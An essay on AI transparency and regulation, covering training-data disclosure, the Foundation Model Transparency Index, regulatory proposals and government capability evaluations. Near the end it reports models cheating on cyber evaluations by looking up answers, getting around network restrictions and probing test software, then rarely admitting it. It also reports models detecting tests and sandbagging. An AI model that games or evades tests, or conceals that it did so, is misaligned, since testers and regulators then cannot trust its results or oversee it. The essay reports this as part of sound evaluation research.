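# Transparency of Training Data and Model Internals as a Precondition for Regulating Frontier AI

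## What developers disclose about their models, from GPT-3 to 2026

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. OpenAI's ChatGPT (November 2022) and Google's Bard (early 2023) brought such models to the general public, and governments began to consider how to regulate them. The developers kept secret both the data their models had learned from and how the models worked. Some critics argued that governments therefore could not regulate the models yet, because a regulator cannot write or enforce sensible rules for a product it cannot examine.

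Under this objection, a regulator must know three things: what a model can do, what its developer trained it on, and how it works inside. These need separate treatment because a developer can disclose one without the others. Companies publish long lists of test results for models whose training data they barely describe, and several let anyone download a model without saying where its training text came from. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

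### How developers make a language model

Developers start by collecting text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists web pages as a primary source, alongside collections of books and Wikipedia. Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and developers discard most of it. For GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), researchers took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent. They selected pages that resembled collections of known quality, removed near-duplicates, and added smaller curated sets. This stage leaves a record that a developer could disclose: the addresses and dates of the pages, the licences for bought material, the filtering code, and the amount of text kept from each source. Islam and Zaman (2026) point out in *What Carries Forward?* that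 a reader who learns only that a developer used Common Crawl still does not know which pages it selected or how it altered them.

Pre-training is the next stage. The developer sets up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A computer feeds the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats the process with more text. Formally, training reduces the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Google trained the largest version of LaMDA, the model that first powered Bard, on 1,024 of its own chips for about 58 days (Thoppilan,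 De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). The records of pre-training include the network's size and design, the computing power and time used, the loss curve, and the copies of the weights that developers save along the way.

After pre-training, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further on examples, ratings and tasks. For LaMDA, Google asked crowdworkers to hold 6,400 conversations with the model, totalling 121,000 turns, and asked others to judge whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Workers also labelled replies for safety. Google used the labels to train the system to discard unsafe candidate replies and rank the rest. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the answers they favour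 more likely. Developers have since added tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and synthetic data written by other models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, observe that such methods are shifting attention away from pre-training on web text.

Training after pre-training also leaves records, including the instructions given to workers, their terms of employment, the ratings, the tasks and their marking schemes, and the names of the models that wrote synthetic text. Training data means everything a model learns from, in pre-training and afterwards. A developer that lists only its web sources has therefore described only part of its training data, and for recent models perhaps not the part that most shapes their behaviour.

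Before release, developers usually run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can perform a given task. A model has a capability if it can do something when someone makes a competent effort to get it to, so a poor score may reflect a poor test. Companies publish the results of these evaluations far more readily than records from earlier in development.

### Weights, activations and three kinds of access

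A network like GPT-3 consists of layers. In simplified form, each layer computes *y* = *f*(*Wx*), where *x* is the list of numbers coming in, *W* is a grid of weights, *f* is a fixed mathematical function, and *y* is the list passed to the next layer. Training sets *W*, which then stays the same for every user and question. The numbers in *y* are activations, which the computer calculates anew each time the model answers. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers passes on 12,288 activations for every token. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals. Nobody wrote these numbers by hand, and someone who obtains all 175 billion of GPT-3's weights still has to work out what they do.

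Outsiders can have three kinds of access to a model, none of which includes its training data. With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and sees only its outputs, as any user of ChatGPT does. Grey-box access adds some further signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to the words it might have chosen. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the weights and activations, retrain the model, or change an activation partway through an answer. A developer that releases open weights gives white-box access to anyone who downloads them.

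### What companies published between 2020 and 2023

Later readers came to miss the kind of table found in the GPT-3 paper, which lists the datasets in the training mix, their sizes, and the share of training examples from each. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.

| Dataset | Size in tokens | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
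| WebText2 (pages behind scraped links) | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| Wikipedia, in English | 3 billion | 3% |

Readers can work out from such a table how heavily training drew on each source. Common Crawl supplied 60 per cent of 300 billion tokens, or 180 billion, so the model trained on less than half of the filtered archive. Training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times, because the researchers chose to repeat the sources they rated highly. They also reported that a bug in their filter had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. But they described Books1 and Books2 only as two collections of books from the internet, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI had not released either.

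Google disclosed about as much about LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that the largest model had 137 billion weights and that the training data contained 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues, 1.56 trillion words in all, with over 90 per cent of the data in English. An appendix gives the mix of sources. They also described the crowdworkers' task in enough detail to show what Google counted as a good answer.

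The practice changed in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI disclosed that it had pre-trained the model on publicly available data and data licensed from other companies, then trained it with human feedback. It gave no further details of the model's size or design, the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset or the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not elaborate on either reason. The first is clear, since rivals read technical reports. The second presumably means that publishing the details would help careless or hostile people build a powerful model. OpenAI added that it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness. That would be confidential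 disclosure, which goes only to a regulator or a vetted auditor, rather than public disclosure, and OpenAI would choose the recipients.

The same document reports results from about three dozen exams, from the American bar exam to sommelier tests, and includes a system card, which describes a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. It discloses a few facts about the training data where they affect a test score. For example, OpenAI disclosed that parts of one benchmark had accidentally ended up in the training set, and that it had deliberately included part of the practice material for another. A regulator in 2023 therefore had more to read about what the model could do than in 2020, but almost nothing about what OpenAI had trained it on.

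Google's report on PaLM 2, from the same year, also left out details about the training data. *Dolma* (2024), a paper presenting an open collection of training text, describes the gaps. The Google researchers said only that the training data was larger than the previous model's, whereas the totals for LaMDA had been disclosed. They identified the sources only by category: web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations. They mentioned filtering out personal information but did not explain how. They did list the most frequent languages with their proportions, and gave some statistics on how often the text mentioned particular demographic groups.

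### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

By October 2023, companies in the field were becoming less transparent, according to Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities created the index to try to measure this. They score developers of foundation models (large language models and similar general-purpose systems) on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company's public information meets a written definition.

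In the 2025 edition of the index, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself (its design, capabilities, risks and release), and 36 cover its use after release. One indicator is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether it discloses the languages in its training text and their proportions. Two members of the team scored each company separately on every indicator and agreed in 89 per cent of cases. The companies then saw their scores and could correct the record or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The index covers only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have told a government a good deal in private.

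The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, which the team rounds to 40 or 41 in its summaries. The table shows the 13 companies in the latest edition, with any earlier scores.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
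| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that describes its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and lets outsiders such as auditors see it. But IBM sells to companies that ask for such assurances, and it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about 10 million dollars, far less than a frontier model costs. Among frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed the least about computing power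 for the models that, by outside estimates, had used the most.

Training data is the weakest area in the index. On the five indicators for the properties of the data (size, languages, subject areas, outside access, replicability), the companies earned 15 per cent of the available points, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25 per cent for usage data, 26 for computing power, 29 for the effects of the models on society, and 31 for the acquisition of training data. Twelve companies published capability evaluations, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a score reflects material the model was trained on. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI also earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Wan and colleagues attribute the lack of disclosure about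 data partly to copyright lawsuits, which make any admission risky, and the lack of disclosure about computing power partly to competition.

The 2025 edition of the index, published that December, still seems to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian business press article dated 13 October, describes the index as in its third edition, and there is no sign of a fourth. The researchers expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires a public summary of it.

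### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

Changes in which companies the index covers account for roughly eleven of the 17 points that the average score lost in one year. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the companies that left had scored somewhat above the rest. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from about 55 to about 49.

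The remaining six points have several causes. The team rewrote the test, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. Many are stricter than before. In 2024 a company earned a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically aimed for in later training. The companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to write a report on themselves, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. The team gathered public information itself on companies that refused but seemed too important to leave out, and these scored about half as high as companies that wrote their own reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which must account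 for some of Mistral's 37-point fall.

However, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16 despite the stricter questions, and there is direct evidence that other developers withdrew information. Wan and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in 2024 and 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its supplier of computing power. Meta stopped stating how many chips it used and gave only the total hours of computation. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model of 2025, though it had done so for earlier Llama models. These cases show that several large developers disclosed less than before, although they cannot be converted into a number of points. The headline figure greatly exaggerates the decline.

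To avoid the problem of shifting criteria, Islam and Zaman applied the same 24 pre-training indicators from the 2025 index to the documents for 41 releases of models with downloadable weights, up to August 2026. Ten model families had successive releases, which allowed 24 comparisons. The later release scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3. Meta's Llama went from 10 to 6 and then up to 8, but no later Llama paper named its data sources and their proportions in as much detail as the first. A lower score does not necessarily mean that the developer withdrew anything, because Islam and Zaman credited an earlier document to a later model only where the developer stated that it still applied. This rule is strict but fair, since a regulator would otherwise have to guess whether the earlier document applied.

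Their audit also shows that developers who release a model's weights often disclose little about its training data. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else averaged about 5 points out of 24. The other 14, whose developers had also published training code and data or the means to reproduce them, averaged 16. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the standard for reporting the size of the training data, but only three met it for subject areas and two for languages. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar result. None of the 16 notable open releases it covers came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires before a model can be called open source.

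Developers do better on other questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checked 39 models against 21 documentation criteria drawn from the EU AI Act. The models averaged 26.9 points out of 42, or 64 per cent. The best score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers designed it with the Act in mind. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models scored 31, or 74 per cent, whereas the company scored 35 out of 100 in the transparency index, which assessed it on o3, a closed model. The two measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but a company may well document a model it gives away more fully than one it sells. The 2025 index is still the most recent systematic assessment of the closed flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which matter most to regulators.

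## The view that disclosure must come before regulation

Critics began making this argument soon after OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. In a 2023 *Financial Times* column, *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency*, Marietje Schaake noted that new proposals for regulating AI appeared almost daily, including calls for research bodies, safety agencies and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who worked on technology policy at Stanford University, doubted that political leaders could develop good policy when they knew so little about AI. Meanwhile, AI companies were growing more secretive as they became more powerful.

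At the Brookings panel *The geopolitics of generative AI* in July 2023, Schaake argued that academics, journalists and civil society groups should be able to study how language models work, as well as see documents from the companies. Otherwise, companies alone would decide what anyone learns about the models. She thought the drafters of the EU AI Act had left out access for researchers, probably by accident, and hoped the negotiators would add it.

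### O'Reilly's comparison with accounting

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, proposed financial reporting as a model for AI disclosure. American companies report their finances under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, a detailed set of common rules. If the law required only that they reflect their true financial condition, each company could decide what that meant, and nobody could compare the results. An independent board writes the rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission makes public companies file reports that follow them, and auditors check the figures. O'Reilly wanted counterparts to all three for AI. Companies had published principles such as "avoid unfair bias", but these gave little idea of what a company would do if, for example, its system recognised faces less accurately for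 some skin colours.

O'Reilly proposed starting with what developers already measured for their own purposes. Medieval merchants invented bookkeeping to manage their ventures, and regulators much later turned such practices into rules. AI developers similarly collect data on how people use their models, attack their own models to find weaknesses, filter outputs, and use human feedback to discourage bad behaviour. O'Reilly wanted them to report regularly, in a common format, to regulators and the public on how these methods work and which metrics they use to judge success. He also favoured a public ledger of incidents and suggested testing by outside laboratories. He would have applied the reporting duty to much smaller companies than those that must publish accounts.

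The history of accounting supports these institutions better than it supports putting disclosure first. According to the Harvard Ash Center, the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise reporting, and they left out railroads and banks. Congress therefore began regulating the securities markets before companies' accounts were comparable. The centre adds that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer. AI reporting is still at an early stage. In September, in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) were asking how to make companies' disclosures more consistent and comparable. Requiring comparable figures before writing any other rule could therefore delay regulation for a very long time.

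### The argument as a series of premises

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rule needs a target. Lawmakers must be able to state which models it covers, what danger it addresses and what would break it.
2. Only developers hold the facts that would identify the target.
3. Developers gain by withholding those facts.
4. Governments must therefore compel developers to disclose them before writing other rules.

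Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, defended the first premise in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California frontier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed that democratic deliberation about AI is "simply impossible" if the public and many experts don't know what companies are building. An uninformed public might pass clueless laws, or fail to act when it should. Their agreement suggests that people can accept this premise whether or not they want strict regulation.

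The fullest case for the second premise is in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which pointed out that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals had built. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield later explained in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) why AI is unusual in this respect. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, test it, and use public science to predict how it will perform. Many important inventions have also been patented, which requires the inventor to publish how the technology works. But academic and government researchers cannot rebuild a frontier model to experiment on it, and trade secret law and confidentiality agreements keep its developer's knowledge private.

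The second premise is too broad. Anyone can query a released model and learn something about what it can do. Developers also cannot disclose how their models work, because they do not know. Hadfield herself stresses that humans cannot currently interpret such software. The premise holds best for training data, unreleased models and internal test results, which outsiders can learn about only through disclosure.

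The third premise rests on commercial incentives. According to a Lawfare article, information can count as a trade secret if it is commercially valuable because competitors do not have it. This can include a model's architecture, its training data, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose their training data. Frontier developers mostly have incentives not to disclose, although IBM's high transparency score shows that some companies gain by doing so.

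Ignorance alone does not justify compelled disclosure, however, since it could equally justify doing nothing. Omaar (2024), in *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, argued after the veto of SB 1047 that legislators did not know enough about how AI harms arise and evolve to design effective rules. On this view, redrafting would not solve the problem. The third premise is needed to rule out simply waiting, because if developers gain from secrecy, waiting will not bring out the facts that only they hold.

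Hadfield and colleagues designed their registry so that lawmakers could write a good disclosure rule even if they know too little to write safety rules. Any developer of a model slightly more capable than GPT-4 would have to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence. The developer would keep the model and the data files, but nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model. Hadfield explains that the threshold marks the limit of the state's knowledge rather than the point where danger begins, so lawmakers can set it without knowing which models are dangerous. This seems a good approach, although it works only for rules that require developers to provide information.

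### The California Report: disclosure as a source of evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. One was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the registry proposal. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' resulting *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes no position on any particular bill. It argues that if governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. It therefore proposes "evidence-generating" policy, which produces the information on which later rules can be based. Public disclosure is one such measure, along with testing by outsiders and reports of harmful incidents.

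Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure would help governments in three ways. Governments buying AI could check what they are buying. Those designing policy could see what developers already do about safety and judge whether more rules are needed. Those enforcing rules could direct their limited staff to the worst cases. The paper recommends more openness in five areas: how developers acquire data, manage risks, protect a model's weights from theft and test models before release, and how people use the models after release. It argues that much of this information should be public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. The registry proposal, by contrast, would have given the information only to governments.

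Bommasani and colleagues draw their historical evidence largely from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful but emphasised uncertainty in public. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators need to see what companies know about their products, though they do not claim that AI developers have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

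Both cases show that secrecy can delay regulation, but not that regulation was impossible without disclosure. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. Yet the first American regulation, a mild warning on cigarette packets, came in 1966. Governments had enough public evidence to act sooner, but industry lobbying and manufactured doubt held them back. ExxonMobil's projections likewise matched those of academics. Access to company files would have made the doubt harder to sustain. That is a good reason to demand access, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in Schaake's title.

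The California Report draws a similar conclusion. It describes transparency as necessary but insufficient for informed decisions, and recommends independent checks under the motto "trust but verify". It also warns against waiting too long. The designers of the early internet left security flaws in place that became very expensive to fix once people depended on the network, and AI policy may have a similarly brief period in which choices are easy to make.

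Some developers accept this version of the argument. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, and forbid them to lie about complying with those frameworks. The company suggested that this would help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. It has an obvious interest in light rules and described rigid government standards as counterproductive, so its support for disclosure is partly a preference for holding off on further regulation.

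### What regulators would have to know

These proposals agree on the need for transparency, but they ask for different information.

| Proposal | Capabilities and safety | Training data | Model internals | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | Developers' own metrics and control methods | Not specified | Not requested | Regulators and the public |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Known capabilities | A description | Size only | Governments, in confidence |
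| Ball and Kokotajlo | Major new capabilities and safety arguments | Training goals, not data | Not requested | Mainly the public |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Risk management and test results | How developers acquired it | Protection of the weights, not the weights themselves | Mainly the public |
| Anthropic | Safety framework and test results | Not requested | Not requested | The public, with redactions |

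All five call for information on what models can do or how developers keep them safe. Two call for information on the sources or content of training data, and none would make developers hand over their weights. The claims that regulators must know a model's capabilities, its training data and its internals therefore each need separate evidence. A regulator might need to know that a model can help someone make a pathogen without needing to know which web pages it learned from.

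Each claim also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, regulation is impossible without the knowledge in question. Schaake's title and the phrase "simply impossible" suggest this, but a law compelling disclosure is itself a regulation, so the claim must mean that no further rules are possible. In the weak form, regulation without the knowledge will be worse. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the weak form, arguing that openness about research would make rules much easier to work out and enforce. Despite his title, O'Reilly also allows exceptions, accepting that some risks, such as the irreversible spread of small models that run on a laptop, might require rules that go beyond what companies already do.

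For training data, the strong form is true of some rules and doubtful for others. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, point out that without seeing what data companies use, copyright holders cannot verify whether their wishes are respected, and privacy watchdogs cannot assess whether a model might have learned from sensitive data. When a rule concerns the data itself, someone has to be able to check the data. It is much less clear that a rule about cyberattacks needs the same information. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes a common assumption that revealing a dataset's contents will let outsiders hold its developer to account. He argues that current disclosure laws leave the practices and reasoning behind the data hidden.

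### Medicines of unknown mechanism

Medicines are a direct test of whether regulators must know how a product works inside. American law forbids companies to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Congress amended the law in 1962 to require proof that a drug is effective as well as safe, according to a court opinion on Justia. The proof must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, usually clinical trials.

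A drug's manufacturer does not have to explain why the drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of ways to study how drugs produce their effects, gives the example of metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes. It entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and scientists still do not fully understand how it works. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counts 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and classes 49 of them, about one in twelve, as having an unclear mechanism.

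This refutes the strong form of the claim about internals, since governments have for decades regulated products whose workings nobody understands. It also weakens the idea that disclosure must come first. Congress did not need to know anything about a particular drug to forbid its sale until the manufacturer had proved it safe and effective. The rule made manufacturers produce the evidence. A legislature could likewise ban the release of frontier models until developers had shown certain test results, and so regulate and obtain information at the same time.

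However, the comparison with medicines strongly supports the claim about capabilities. The FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown only because it requires evidence of the drug's effects, and a manufacturer that withholds its trial results cannot sell the drug. The comparison also supports the weak form of the claim about internals. Companies can sometimes shorten or skip the middle phase of trials when scientists understand a drug's mechanism well. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the agency's latest draft would accept information about the mechanism as supporting evidence alongside a single clinical trial. Understanding how a drug works can thus replace some of the evidence regulators would otherwise require.

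Medicines also offer no precedent for keeping training data secret. The nearest equivalents in a drug are its ingredients and how it is made. The FDA registers products and factories, inspects the factories, and requires documents that track a drug through the supply chain, so it can find out what a drug contains even if it doesn't know why the drug works.

Drug trials are also a weaker comparison for capability tests than they seem. A drug trial tests a fixed substance, at a stated dose, for a particular condition. A frontier model has countless uses, and what testers find it can do depends partly on how hard they try. Medicine has well-established trial methods, whereas Bommasani and colleagues found that AI tests were not yet comparably rigorous. They also cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. A model, unlike a drug, could then behave differently during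 the test and lead testers to underestimate the harm it might do after release. Good results on a capability evaluation therefore give a regulator less assurance than a successful drug trial does, so regulators have more reason to want other evidence about a model than about a drug.

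## The view that regulators should judge what models do, not what is inside them

Drug regulators judge a medicine mainly by its effects, and one reply to the disclosure-first argument is that governments can judge AI models the same way. A regulator that can test what a model can do would not need to know which texts it learned from or how it computes its answers. Another reply is that regulators do not need government tests either and can rely on outcomes and a few measurable facts, such as the harm a model has caused, the amount of computation used to train it, or its developer's spending.

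### A government capability evaluation, step by step

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April 2026 test of how well Anthropic's model could carry out cyberattacks. Such evaluations begin with a threat, in this case an attacker who has already got into a company's network and directs a model to take over the rest.

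AISI then needed a task to stand in for the threat. Its simpler tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps. A model that completed each step 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete 32 steps in a row only about 27 per cent of the time (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

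The third step is what testers call elicitation, or trying to draw out the ability. AISI told the model outright to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens in each of ten attempts. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions in public versions of a model. Otherwise they might mistake a refusal for an inability.

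Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The last step is to judge what the score means outside the laboratory. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. It did not claim more, because the simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which ends in industrial control systems. AISI concluded little from that failure, because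 the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part.

AISI's judgement has no legal effect. The institute passes its findings to developers and neither approves nor bans models. A regulator would also need a rule stating the consequence of each result. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could move towards such a system in stages. Companies would first share the results of their own safety tests, independent bodies would later run the tests, and regulators could eventually use the results to decide whether to allow a release. If the results were unsatisfactory, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

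None of the five steps required AISI to know what Anthropic had trained the model on or to inspect its weights. This is good evidence against the strong form of the claim that regulators must know a model's data and internals, at least for rules about cyberattacks. But the evaluation did require Anthropic's cooperation, because only the developer can supply a model before release or switch off its safeguards. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it also tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. EU law gives the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for frontier models, the power to evaluate them. Elsewhere governments mostly depend on developers' goodwill, which may not get them enough access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues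 (2026) note that AISI and another evaluator had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warn that limited access and time lead evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities.

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. AISI, which tested only cyber skills, found that it performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two estimates are fairly close, but a law that depended on the size of the gap would have to specify which tests to use.

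### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have been tested for long enough.

The chance that a model solves a task at least once depends heavily on the number of attempts. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 100, this is about 87 per cent, so a model with a reported success rate of 2 per cent will probably succeed for anyone willing to try a hundred times. A tester who makes only ten attempts with this model has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing but failures. After ten failures in a row, the tester still cannot rule out a success rate as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per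 cent confidence level.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about 10 dollars each on average, so a hundred would cost only around 1,000 dollars. But estimating the chance of success over many attempts from an average success rate assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model fails every time because it lacks a piece of knowledge, the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. An average of 2 per cent across a set of tasks might even mean that the model always solves two tasks in a hundred and never the rest. The person making the attempts must also be able to recognise a success. That is easy for someone breaking into a network and much harder for someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen, where each attempt may take weeks and a failure may reveal nothing about its cause.

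Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use in each attempt. AISI and the security company Irregular found that every doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cyber tasks. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' abilities.

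Later work extended this finding to software engineering, mathematics and academic questions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* proposes reporting a curve of scores at each budget instead of a single number. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the reported score is only a lower bound. No model completed "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a cyber task one recent model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The estimate was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. On a set of health questions, however, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. A flat curve gives a regulator some reason to think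 that larger budgets would not change the result, although better tools or further training still might.

Even a well-funded test applies only to the version tested. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the weights from later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. If a regulator had cleared the model because it could not finish "Cooling Tower", that result would no longer have held, even though the model's name had not changed. Rules based on tests therefore need to specify when a developer must resubmit a model, and the regulator has to find out that the developer has altered it.

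Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. Models looked up answers online, got around network restrictions or probed the testing software for clues. When researchers asked afterwards, the models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. A score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability only if testers have checked how the model succeeded, and even then only for the task tested. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so success there does not show that a model could damage a well-protected company.

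### Models that recognise tests

The main objection to relying on tests, which Bommasani and colleagues raised, is that models can often detect them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In 96 per cent of runs of one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

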